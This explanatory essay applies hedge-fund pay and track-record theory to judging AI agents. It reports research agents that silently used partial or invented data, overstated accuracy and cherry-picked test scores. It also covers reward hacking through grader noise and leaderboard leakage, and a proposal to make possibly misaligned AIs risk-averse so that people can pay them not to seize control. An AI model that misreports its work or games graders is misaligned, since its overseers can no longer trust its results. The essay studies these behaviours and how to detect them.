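A *clawback* requires a manager to return earlier bonuses after a later loss. For a manager whose fund can only grow or collapse, this is much like postponing every bonus until the end. In the ten-year example, an unskilled manager whose fund survives would collect a postponed bonus of $43 million. The chance of survival is 39%, so the bonus is worth about $17 million on average, in addition to the yearly 2% fee. (*The Hedge Fund Game* gives $43 million as the expected bonus, but leaves out the chance of collapse.) Waiting lowers the chance of being paid but raises the payment, because a surviving fund has had longer to compound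 its gains.

Requiring managers to invest their own money in the fund doesn't deter them either. The bet is fair, so on average their own stake loses nothing. They can also cancel the risk to their stake by making opposite trades elsewhere.

Penalties put off skilled managers as well as unskilled ones. Suppose each manager has to deposit $10 million for a year and forfeits it if the fund collapses. The skilled manager could have earned an extra $1 million by investing that money, so will accept only a fee above $1 million. The unskilled manager has a 10/11 chance of collecting the fee and a 1/11 chance of losing $10 million, so also breaks even at a fee of $1 million. Foster and Young prove that any penalty that keeps out unskilled managers who care only about their average earnings also keeps out skilled ones. A penalty might deter more cautious unskilled managers, but they can reduce their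 risk by running several funds with separate bets.

Seeing the manager's positions helps because an investor who knows that a fund has sold $110 million of options can recognize the danger before the index falls. In *The Not-So-Real-McCoy* (2008), an article for investors, Foster and Young conclude that "the only solution is far greater transparency". Transparency can also fail if the investor doesn't understand the positions, since a manager can disguise a simple bet as a complicated set of trades.

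### What a track record can prove

The impossibility result is about pay, and Foster and Young contrast it with measures of performance, some of which a manager cannot manipulate. *A Markov Test for Alpha* (Foster, Stine and Young, 2011) constructs one such measure from a fact about fair bets. Someone who starts with $1, makes only fair bets and cannot go into debt has at most a 1 in 20 chance of finishing with $20 or more, because otherwise the average result would exceed $1.

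To apply the test, an investor subtracts the safe rate and the effect of the general market from a fund's returns and compounds what is left. If $1 has grown to $20, an unskilled manager had at most a 5% chance of doing so well. A manager who beats the benchmark by 10% a year reaches only $2.59 after ten years, which an unskilled manager could match 39% of the time. Getting that chance below 5% takes 32 years. Standard tests give an answer much sooner, but they estimate risk from the fund's past ups and downs, so they can wrongly indicate skill in a fund that hasn't collapsed yet.

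Foster and colleagues applied their test to Berkshire Hathaway. Considered alone, its record had at most a 0.00095 probability of arising by luck. But they chose Berkshire because it had done so well. If it was the best of 500 stocks, the upper bound becomes 500 × 0.00095 = 0.475, which is no evidence of skill. A company that picks the best of 500 agents has to make the same correction.

### Makarov and Plantin's reply

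Makarov and Plantin (2015), in *Rewarding Trading Skills without Inducing Gambling*, are more hopeful about pay. In their model, investors judge a manager's skill by her returns and move their money accordingly. She can secretly make trades that have no real advantage but temporarily improve her reputation. She is most tempted to do this when she is impatient or when a good reputation would bring in a lot of money that she could invest profitably. Managers who showed early promise and then disappointed are especially likely to gamble. In a simplified version of the model, the best gamble is to sell insurance against disasters and add random variation so that investors can't recognise the trade.

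The proposed contract postpones the manager's pay to dates that depend on her cumulative performance. A lucky gamble can raise her reputation only temporarily, so a long enough delay removes her reason to gamble. The promised pay also changes over time so that staying is always worth at least as much to her as leaving. This supports the idea behind deferred bonuses and clawbacks, but a fixed delay may be wrong.

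The result is compatible with Foster and Young's because it answers a different question. Foster and Young ask whether pay can keep unskilled managers out, while Makarov and Plantin ask how to stop a manager from gambling to protect her reputation. Makarov and Plantin's answer works only if true skill eventually shows in the returns and the investors and the manager can keep to a contract until then. If a bet is as well hidden as the one that copies a 10% return, that could take longer than a manager's career.

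### How well does the comparison fit AI agents?

A company that buys research from another firm's AI agent and sees only the final reports is in much the same position as a hedge-fund investor. Like a fund manager, an agent can produce a misleading record without planning to. Training that rewards steady gains and rarely includes large losses can produce an agent that takes hidden risks.

The comparison no longer holds when the company runs the agent itself, because it can record everything the agent does and restart it from any point. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) suggests storing AI scientists' reasoning, data and code, at least temporarily, so that others can look for fraud or incompetence. Theoretical and computational work can also be replicated without further physical resources, which is a large advantage over fund management and battery chemistry.

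Attempts can also be cheap. TTT-Discover cost two cents per attempt, and at that price 100,000 attempts would cost $2,000. The long run that Makarov and Plantin rely on could then take days, if the company keeps using the same model. One model's record is weaker evidence about its replacement.

Penalties also work differently for AI agents. Foster and Young's argument against them relies on skilled managers being able to take their money and talent elsewhere. An AI agent in training can't leave, so the developer can deduct every loss in full without driving good agents away. But the developer can deduct only the losses it sees, and a loss that happens once in 1,000 attempts will be missing from about 90% of training runs of 100 attempts.

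Investors are better off in one respect, because a fund's gains are real money, whereas an AI agent's win may be a grading error.

### What the logs add

At minimum, a full log shows how many attempts were behind a result. On the same task, luck is a more likely explanation for three wins in 10,000 attempts than for three wins in ten. A log can also show whether the attempts were near-copies of each other and whether the agent did the work it reported.

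In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) measured how much logs help an auditor. They studied Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two systems that carry out research projects and write papers about them. The auditor, an AI model, looked for unsuitable benchmarks, leaks of test data into training, misused metrics and selective reporting of good test results. For each fault, it judged 200 projects, half of which had it.

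| What the auditor saw | Correct verdicts | Faulty projects caught | Sound projects wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| The paper | 51.4% | 47.0% | 44.3% |
| The paper, logs and code | 74.0% | 78.3% | 30.0% |

The paper alone was little better than guessing, which would have been right half the time. The logs and code clearly helped, but not enough to establish whether a particular project was faulty. If one project in ten were faulty, only about 22% of the projects flagged with their help would have the fault.

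The figures may also overstate how well the auditor detects faults. Some faults were rare or absent in the systems' own work, so Luo and colleagues planted them by editing the code and changing the logs to match. An agent trying to hide a fault would leave less evidence.

Their other experiments show why a paper can reveal so little. In one, they randomly flipped 20% or 30% of the labels in a dataset, so no method should have scored much above 80% or 70% on the test. In five of its 20 runs, The AI Scientist v2 used only part of the data or made up a new dataset, and some of these runs reported 100% accuracy. The papers did not always mention these changes. *Beyond Execution* (2026) warns that when an experiment is hard to run, an agent may use less data or fewer training steps without saying so. The program still runs without errors and produces a plausible number.

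Luo and colleagues also tested how the systems choose which experiment to pursue or report. They took sets of five experiments and swapped the test results so that the experiment with the worst training and validation results had the best test result. The AI Scientist v2 chose that experiment 49% of the time, up from 0% before the swap, and Agent Laboratory chose it 10% of the time, up from 1%. In effect, both systems were sometimes picking the best of five test scores, although test data should have played no part in the choice. Someone who reads only the resulting paper cannot tell that the reported score was the best of five.

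Reading logs can take a lot of work. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) describes evaluators who spent hours tracing the code and logs of an earlier AI Scientist to find out what it had actually optimised, which took almost as much effort as the original research. The paper proposes that a research agent be called auditable only if checking a claim takes far less effort than producing it.

Auditors can also miss evidence they have been given. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) reports a test in which AI auditors checked 50 claims from each of three research agents. The auditors were less accurate with the records of two existing agents than with those of the paper's own system, which tracks the source of each claim. In one case, an agent's report had dropped a warning that the agent had used the same validation data both to select a model and to evaluate it, and all three auditors missed the omission.

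An agent that writes its own log can leave out failed attempts, so the company should have separate software record every run. The company can also question a copy of the agent, as Arcadia Impact did in its check-ins, but the copy's explanation may be false.

### Different answers from the same data

Even a complete and accurate log records only what one agent did. Another agent might have made equally reasonable choices and reached the opposite conclusion.

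Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, ran AI analysts 4,946 times on three questions. One was whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty-nine teams of human researchers had already studied that question, and 20 of them found significant evidence of bias. The other two were whether AI assistance slows programmers down and whether people who watch more television news have policy views that fit their ideology more closely. For each question, every analyst had the same data and had to estimate the same quantity.

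An AI auditor with access to the full transcripts rejected a third of the runs. Results still varied widely among the runs that passed, and on the television question even the direction of the effect varied. The differences came from analytical choices, such as which other variables to adjust for and whether to pool data from different elections.

The instructions also affected the analysts' conclusions. Some prompts described the hypothesis as implausible, while others openly encouraged the analyst to search for supporting results. The share of analysts who supported the hypothesis differed between these two groups by 34 to 66 percentage points, depending on the question. The auditor rejected 57% of the runs with the strongest encouragement, compared with 23% of those with neutral instructions. Excluding the rejected runs narrowed the gap between the two groups but did not eliminate it.

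An agent could therefore run many analyses and report only a favorable one, even if the grader were perfectly consistent and every analysis were defensible. If 30% of reasonable analyses support a claim, an agent that runs ten independent ones has a 97% chance of finding at least one that does. An auditor who examines only that analysis may find nothing wrong with it.

Bertran and colleagues recommend reporting the full range of results and disclosing the prompts. Choosing the method in advance can also help. When they gave AI analysts one human team's documented method for studying the referees, the analysts' estimates clustered around the team's own. Agreement doesn't prove the estimates are correct, though, because the method may be flawed and AI analysts may overlook the same problems.

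### Odds stated in advance

A company can learn much more from a few wins if the agent predicts beforehand which attempts are likely to succeed. Suppose three of an agent's 1,000 attempts succeed. That gives only a rough idea of its success rate. But if the agent had picked 20 attempts in advance as its best prospects, and all three wins were among them, that would be strong evidence that it can predict to some extent which attempts will work. A random pick of 20 would include all three wins only about 7 times in a million.

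More generally, the agent can give a probability q for each attempt, and the company can score these forecasts afterwards. A common penalty is

(q − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. If the true probability is p, the average penalty is lowest when q = p, so an agent that wants a low penalty should state its honest estimate. The company has to record the forecasts before the attempts begin and keep all of them. Otherwise the agent could make many forecasts and point only to the good ones.

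The forecasts must also be about verified results. If the misfire agent has an accurate estimate of the judge's error rate, it can correctly predict that each report has a 1% chance of scoring 100, even though its recipes are worthless.

Small probabilities are hard to test. With this penalty, an agent that forecasts a 0.2% chance when the true chance is 0.1% scores only one-millionth of a point worse per attempt, on average. An agent can also make its pessimistic forecasts come true by not trying hard. A poor forecaster may still be a good researcher. The models that Wang and colleagues tested were badly overconfident about their answers, so a company that trusted only well-calibrated agents might reject some useful ones.

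### Running it again

For many computational tasks, a company can come close to rerunning an AI agent's work. It can save the agent's state at several points, restart it from each with fresh random numbers, and count how often it succeeds. Nobody can rerun a year of the stock market this way to see how often a fund would have collapsed.

Suppose a winning run took 50 steps. If none of 20 restarts from step 10 succeed but 12 of 20 restarts from step 40 do, something between those steps made success much more likely. The company can then read that part of the log to see whether the agent had a good idea or found a flaw in the grader.

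Failed restarts are weaker evidence. An honest attempt with a 1% chance of success has an 82% chance of failing in all 20 restarts. Restarting with the same random numbers can reproduce the original luck exactly. This may confirm that the log is genuine, but it doesn't show how likely success was.

The company can also rerun the whole task with an averaged grader, which grades each submission several times and returns the mean. In the earlier example, the grader has noise of 5 points and each agent keeps the best of sixteen scores. Averaging sixteen gradings per submission cuts the lottery-farmer's expected gain in score from 8.8 points to 2.2. For a searcher whose outputs have a quality spread of 5 points, it raises the real gain from 6.2 points to 8.6. An agent that stops resubmitting under the averaged grader was therefore probably exploiting the noise.

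Like simple regrading, this test fails when the grader makes the same mistake every time. It can also fail if the agent recognises the rerun as a test and behaves better than usual. Reruns are of little use when the result depends on the outside world, because they can't undo the effects of the first run, such as a customer's memory of refusing an offer or damage to a furnace.

### Using up a test set

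Fresh held-out data gives an unbiased estimate of how well a winning method works on data of that kind. However, an AI model may have already seen data that is new to the company. Luo and colleagues invented a puzzle task because models may have seen almost any existing dataset during training. In pilot runs for the study of AI analysts, some agents recalled published findings instead of analysing the data they were given. Flaws in how data is collected also affect fresh data collected the same way.

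A held-out test also becomes less reliable with reuse. Bertran and colleagues note that an analyst who keeps returning to the same data can end up fitting its quirks, even if no single step looks unsound.

A simple attack shows how correct scores can together give away some of a test's answers. Suppose a test has 1,000 yes-or-no questions and reports a score for every submission. An agent that knows nothing submits 100 sets of random answers, each of which scores about 50%. It reverses every answer in the sets that scored below 50%, then answers each question by a majority vote of all 100 sets. The result will score about 60% on this test and 50% on any other.

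In 2015 the computer scientists Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt proposed a rule for machine-learning competitions, called the *Ladder*, that limits this leakage. The leaderboard reports a new score only when a submission beats the previous best by more than a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old score. If the best score so far is 50% and the margin is 5 points, the chance that at least one of the 100 random submissions will get a new score is only about 7%. Without different scores to compare, the agent has almost no basis for choosing which submissions to combine.

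The margin also hides small improvements, so an agent that finds a real gain of 2 points gets no credit for it and may abandon a promising approach. If the margin is too small, lucky scores count as improvements again. The Ladder was designed for tests that give the same submission the same score each time. If the grader has noise of 5 points, a resubmitted draft has about a 16% chance of scoring more than 5 points above its true level, so the company would need to average several gradings first.

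Limiting the number of submissions is simpler, but Wen and colleagues found that only extremely tight caps suppressed their agents' exploits. A company can avoid much of the difficulty by keeping a second test set, never showing the agents their scores on it, and using it only once, to test the final choice. If that choice fails and the company has the agents try again, they have learned something from that test too, so the next final choice needs new data.

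## Whose attitude to risk should count, and does penalising variance help?

Even if the battery company knows the exact odds of every outcome and has a grader that never makes a mistake, it may be right to turn down a gamble with a higher average payoff. Say it has $10 million and must choose between a project that is sure to earn $1 million and one with an even chance of earning $12 million or losing $9 million. The second project earns $1.5 million on average, but it has a 50% chance of leaving the company with only $1 million.

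Economists describe this kind of caution with a *utility* function, which gives each outcome a number for how much it matters to whoever is choosing. If every doubling of its wealth matters equally to the company, its utility is the logarithm of its wealth. The gamble leaves it with $22 million or $1 million, which is as good as having √(22 × 1) = $4.7 million for certain and worse than the $11 million it would have after the safe project. A company with $10 billion and the same utility function would value the gamble at about $1.49 million and take it. Neither company is making a mistake, because they have different amounts to lose. Maximising an expected value makes sense only after somebody has decided what to average.

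Some common preferences don't fit any utility function. Most people prefer $1 million for certain to a bet that pays $5 million with probability 10%, $1 million with probability 89% and otherwise nothing. Most also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. If u is utility, the first preference implies that 0.11 × u($1 million) is greater than 0.10 × u($5 million) + 0.01 × u(0), and the second implies that it is smaller. Philosophers disagree about whether such preferences are irrational, but an agent that acts for people will encounter them.

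Suppose an agent takes the $12 million gamble on behalf of the smaller company, which scores it on profit, and the grader records every gain and loss correctly. Score and true value are identical if the company measures true value in dollars, but if it measures true value in utility, choosing the gamble raises the expected score and lowers expected true value, which is a reversal in the sense of Skalse and colleagues. Even then, an agent that had no reason to think the company was cautious hasn't exploited anything. It has the wrong attitude to risk, which the company can fix by telling the agent how cautious to be. The case for calling it reward hacking is much stronger if the agent knew that the company would refuse the gamble and took it anyway because the score counted only dollars.

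### User, developer or society?

In *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024) ask who should set an agent's attitude to risk. They wrote the paper for the research group Rethink Priorities, with funding from OpenAI. No single setting will suit everyone. In one well-known set of experiments the paper cites, 56–81% of participants were risk-averse, 13–29% were risk-neutral and 6–15% sought risk.

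They describe two kinds of agent. A *proxy* stands in for its user, like an assistant that sends e-mails in the user's name, and should take the risks that the user would take. An *off-the-shelf tool* is more like a retirement fund, where experts choose a few levels of risk and publish the track records, and the user picks one. In their example, a conservative portfolio would have returned 8.1% a year from 1970 to 2014 with a maximum loss of 14%, and an aggressive one 10.0% with a maximum loss of 44%. None of the options puts everything in stocks.

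The choice between an off-the-shelf tool and a proxy depends partly on why people are cautious. A financial adviser might secretly stake a cautious client's savings on a wild bet and win. If the client was cautious only to protect her money, she has lost nothing, and an off-the-shelf tool would suit her. If she also minds having her savings put at risk, she has lost something even though she is richer, and a proxy would suit her.

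An agent that adopts its user's attitude to risk can also affect other people. A self-driving car whose owner hates being late might drive 30 miles an hour over the limit. Many risk-seeking agents in one market could push up prices and force cautious people to take risks they dislike, much as fast traffic forces slow drivers to speed up. Clatterbuck and colleagues therefore consider arrangements between full control by the user and full control by the developer, such as matching the user's attitude only within limits.

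The philosopher Lara Buchak proposes that an agent that doesn't know its user's attitude to risk should assume the most cautious attitude that is reasonable. In her example, a carpool driver discovers that the seat belts in the back don't work. The driver needs everyone's permission to set off without them, but not to fix them and arrive late. Clatterbuck and colleagues object that an overcautious agent also does harm, by depriving people of gains they wanted a chance at. Treating that harm as less important than a loss is already risk-averse. The seat-belt case is persuasive because nobody can undo a serious injury, but the cautious default is much less attractive for a research agent whose failures each waste two cents of computing.

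If nobody sets an attitude, the agent will have whatever attitude its training produced. Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, offered nine models a choice between a sure amount and an even gamble worth 10 tokens on average. Four of the nine behaved much the same whether the tokens were for the model, another AI or a person. Claude Opus 5 was more careful with a person's tokens. It valued the gamble at 9.1 tokens for itself and 8.0 for a person. (A risk-neutral model comes out at about 9.5, because the sure amounts rise a token at a time.)

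Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were also more cautious when the stakes were higher. When the gamble's average payoff rose from $10 to $10 million, the share of it that Claude Sonnet 5 would give up for certainty rose from about 10% to 24%, and GPT-5.6 Sol's share rose from zero to about 8%. A company that tests an agent with small sums may therefore find it more cautious with the real budget. Mikaelson and colleagues used only even odds, so we can infer little from their results about gambles with a one-in-a-hundred chance of winning. They have also not yet tested whether these attitudes predict reward hacking.

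### When many copies make the same bet

A developer has a reason to want an AI agent to be less cautious than its users would like. Thoma (2022), in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, contrasts the perspective of a single user with that of the agent's designer, who in effect makes thousands of similar choices at once. The user may reasonably be risk-averse, but she argues that the designer should want the agent to be risk-neutral in each choice, because this will almost certainly produce better results in total.

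Clatterbuck and colleagues give the example of a coin flip that wins $1,000 or loses $750. Many people would refuse one bet but accept a hundred. The average gain per bet is $125, not the $250 they give, which is the sum of the two outcomes. One bet loses money half the time, but a hundred independent bets lose money overall only about 7% of the time.

This reassures only someone who receives the total. If a hundred users each make one bet, about fifty of them lose $750, and the other users' winnings do not make up for their losses.

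It also requires the bets to be independent. Suppose each bet has standard deviation σ and every pair of bets has correlation ρ. The variance of the sum of n bets is nσ² from the bets themselves plus n(n − 1)ρσ² from the pairs. Dividing by n² and taking the square root gives

standard deviation of the average = σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

As n grows, the second term vanishes but the first stays. For bets with the same average and spread as the coin flip, σ is $875:

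| Correlation between bets | 1 bet | 100 bets | 10,000 bets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $875 | $88 | $9 |
| 0.1 | $875 | $289 | $277 |
| 0.5 | $875 | $622 | $619 |
| 1 | $875 | $875 | $875 |

Even a correlation of 0.1 makes ten thousand bets about as risky, per bet, as ten independent ones. The average gain is $125 in every row, so a risk-neutral principal would be indifferent to the correlation, but one that could go bankrupt would care about it a great deal.

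Copies of one model are likely to share errors, since they have the same training and the same gaps in their knowledge. Models from different companies also seem to share errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) tested older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on forecasts of 568 events and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. At that correlation, even a very large number of bets spreads risk only about as well as 1.3 independent ones.

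Putting 0.77 straight into the formula for copies of a research agent would be a mistake, because Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus what happened. A surprising event therefore gives every forecaster an error in the same direction, however independently they reasoned. Jo (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, argues more generally that any claim of excessive agreement depends on a choice about what independence would look like. Still, all three models overestimated how likely events were, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. Copies that bet using such forecasts would tend to overpay for "yes" on unrelated questions, and making more bets would not cancel out the error. Better models may not solve this, as *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models make similar mistakes.

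### What happens if we subtract the variance?

A simple way to discourage gambling is to train or select agents on

average score − λ × variance of score

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The next table applies it to the four agents from the start, with λ = 0.01, and adds a *reliable cheat* that has found a loophole and scores 1 every time for worthless work. The third column of figures subtracts only the variance that comes from grader noise.

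| Agent | Average score | With variance penalty | With noise penalty | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | 1 | 0.01 | 1 | 1 |
| Misfire | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Hidden-cost | 1 | 0.01 | 1 | −1.97 |
| Steady | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Reliable cheat | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The variance penalty can't distinguish the discovery agent from the misfire agent at any λ, because their scores have the same distribution. All three gamblers beat the steady agent when λ is below about 0.005 and lose to it when λ is higher, so a penalty large enough to reject the two bad gamblers also rejects the company's best agent. The reliable cheat ranks first at any positive λ, so training with this penalty would favour agents that cheat consistently.

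The penalty also applies to good surprises. With λ = 0.02, the discovery agent scores 1 − 0.02 × 99 = −0.98, which is worse than the 0 for doing nothing. An agent trained this way would refuse a free lottery ticket, which even a very cautious person would accept. Clatterbuck and colleagues describe two bets that each gain about 4.5 on average. One is a coin flip that wins 10 or loses 1, and the other has a one-in-a-million chance of winning 5.5 million and otherwise loses 1. Both can lose at most 1, but the second has a million times the variance.

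A variance penalty is appropriate when a principal is mildly risk-averse and the gambles are small, because subtracting a multiple of the variance is then a good approximation to the principal's utility. The penalty should apply to the variance of total true value for the principal. A company that pools a hundred independent projects shouldn't penalise each project as if it were the only one, and a company that tries thirty recipes and keeps the best has reason to want more variance.

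Penalising only grader noise separates the misfire agent from the discovery agent, but the company has to measure the noise by grading reports at least twice, and it can easily miss rare errors. Two gradings of the same report from the misfire agent disagree about 2% of the time. If the company grades 100 reports twice, it has a 14% chance of seeing no disagreement and concluding that the grader has no noise. With 300 reports the chance falls to about 0.2%, but the company would expect only six disagreements, so its estimate of the noise could easily be off by 40%.

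A noise penalty can also be unfair. Judges may waver more over unusual work than over routine work, and the penalty would then lower an honest agent's score because the judges were uncertain. Regrading only the winning reports is simpler. If the company replaces the old scores with the new ones, the discovery agent's average stays at 1 and the misfire agent's drops to 0.01. This requires one extra grading per hundred reports. Neither method catches the hidden-cost agent or the reliable cheat.

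### AIs that are cautious with their own money

A separate proposal concerns risks to the AI's own resources, such as money and computing power, rather than risks in the results of its task. In Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), the philosophers Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill argue that developers should try to make AIs risk-averse about these resources, as a safeguard in case an AI turns out to be *misaligned* (to have goals its developers did not intend). A risk-averse AI would take $40 for certain over an even chance of $100 or nothing.

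The safeguard is that people could afford to pay it to cooperate. A risk-neutral AI with a 50% chance of seizing control of everything would demand more than half of everything to refrain. Thornley and MacAskill suggest aiming for *constant absolute risk aversion*, in which the AI's caution about a given gamble doesn't change as it gets richer. Their example is

utility = 1 − e^(−0.01w)

where w is the AI's wealth in dollars. Utility never exceeds 1, however large the prize. Suppose a failed rebellion leaves the AI with nothing, and it believes that people will keep a promise to pay x dollars with probability 51%. It prefers to cooperate if

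0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)) > 0.50

which holds when x is above 100 × ln 51, or about $393. Spread over time, with the AI discounting future money at 10% a year, that is roughly 10 cents a day. The method fails if the AI is surer of winning than of being paid. Too much caution is also dangerous, because an extremely risk-averse AI would rather steal $10 with near certainty than wait for a larger payment that might not come.

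Valuable work requires risk, which is the obvious objection to making an AI risk-averse. An AI that runs a company has to invest in projects that may fail, and much research is unlikely to succeed. Thornley and MacAskill reply that the AI would be cautious only about its own resources, and that its pay can make it bold with other people's. Most hedge-fund traders are risk-averse about their own wealth, so their employers design bonuses that encourage them to be closer to risk-neutral with the fund's money.

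Paying a risk-averse AI less can by itself bring its choices closer to those of a risk-neutral agent. Suppose an AI with the utility function above chooses between the steady agent's plan and the discovery agent's, and the company pays it for each point of verified value. At $10 a point, it prefers the steady plan, because it values a sure $5 more than a 1% chance of $1,000. At 10 cents a point, it values the discovery plan 1.9 times as highly as the steady plan, while a risk-neutral agent would value it twice as highly.

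That answers the objection where the company can verify the results. Where it can't, an AI can exploit payment like any other score, even if it is cautious about money. An AI that is paid more for a higher best score still gains by resubmitting the same draft. For work that is hard to judge, such as safety research, Thornley and MacAskill suggest audits, having a second AI criticise the work, or paying years later when people can evaluate it. With a five-year delay, the $394 offer becomes about $633. They accept that the AI must still believe good work is more likely than bad work or rebellion to earn the payment.

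### Does trained caution carry over?

Developers can safely train an AI only on small gambles, but the safeguard matters when the stakes are enormous. Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, a July study with Thornley among its authors, trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on low-stakes choices and then tested it on stakes up to 98 orders of magnitude larger. These are the rates at which it chose the safe option, which stands for cooperating with people:

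| Training | Safe choices at astronomical stakes |
|---|---|
| None | 2% |
| Adjusting the model's internal activity | 39% |
| Learning from pairs of better and worse answers | 52% |
| Imitating worked answers | About 70% |

The effect also appeared in other small models. The change is large for such simple training, but a safeguard that fails three times in ten is unreliable, and Zhang and colleagues call reliable generalisation an open problem. The choices were also hypothetical, so the model had nothing to gain by rebelling.

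In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (September 2026), Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues described the desired character in statements such as "I am risk-averse, not timid" and trained four models to behave as if they always had that description in front of them. When the question format changed, the best versions of the two Qwen models chose correctly 90% and 95% of the time, compared with 46–57% for models trained on worked answers or pairs of answers. On the two Gemma models, the older methods did as well or better. The larger Gemma model also became too cautious. In every question designed to test for this, it turned down gambles that it should have taken.

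Two of the side effects could make such an AI less useful. In the Gemma models, the caution spread to choices about another user's money, though less strongly than to choices about computing time. An agent trained to be careful with its own resources might therefore become too careful with its principal's, unless its pay corrects for that. All four models also developed a stronger preference for immediate rewards, which would make it harder to motivate them with payments five years later.
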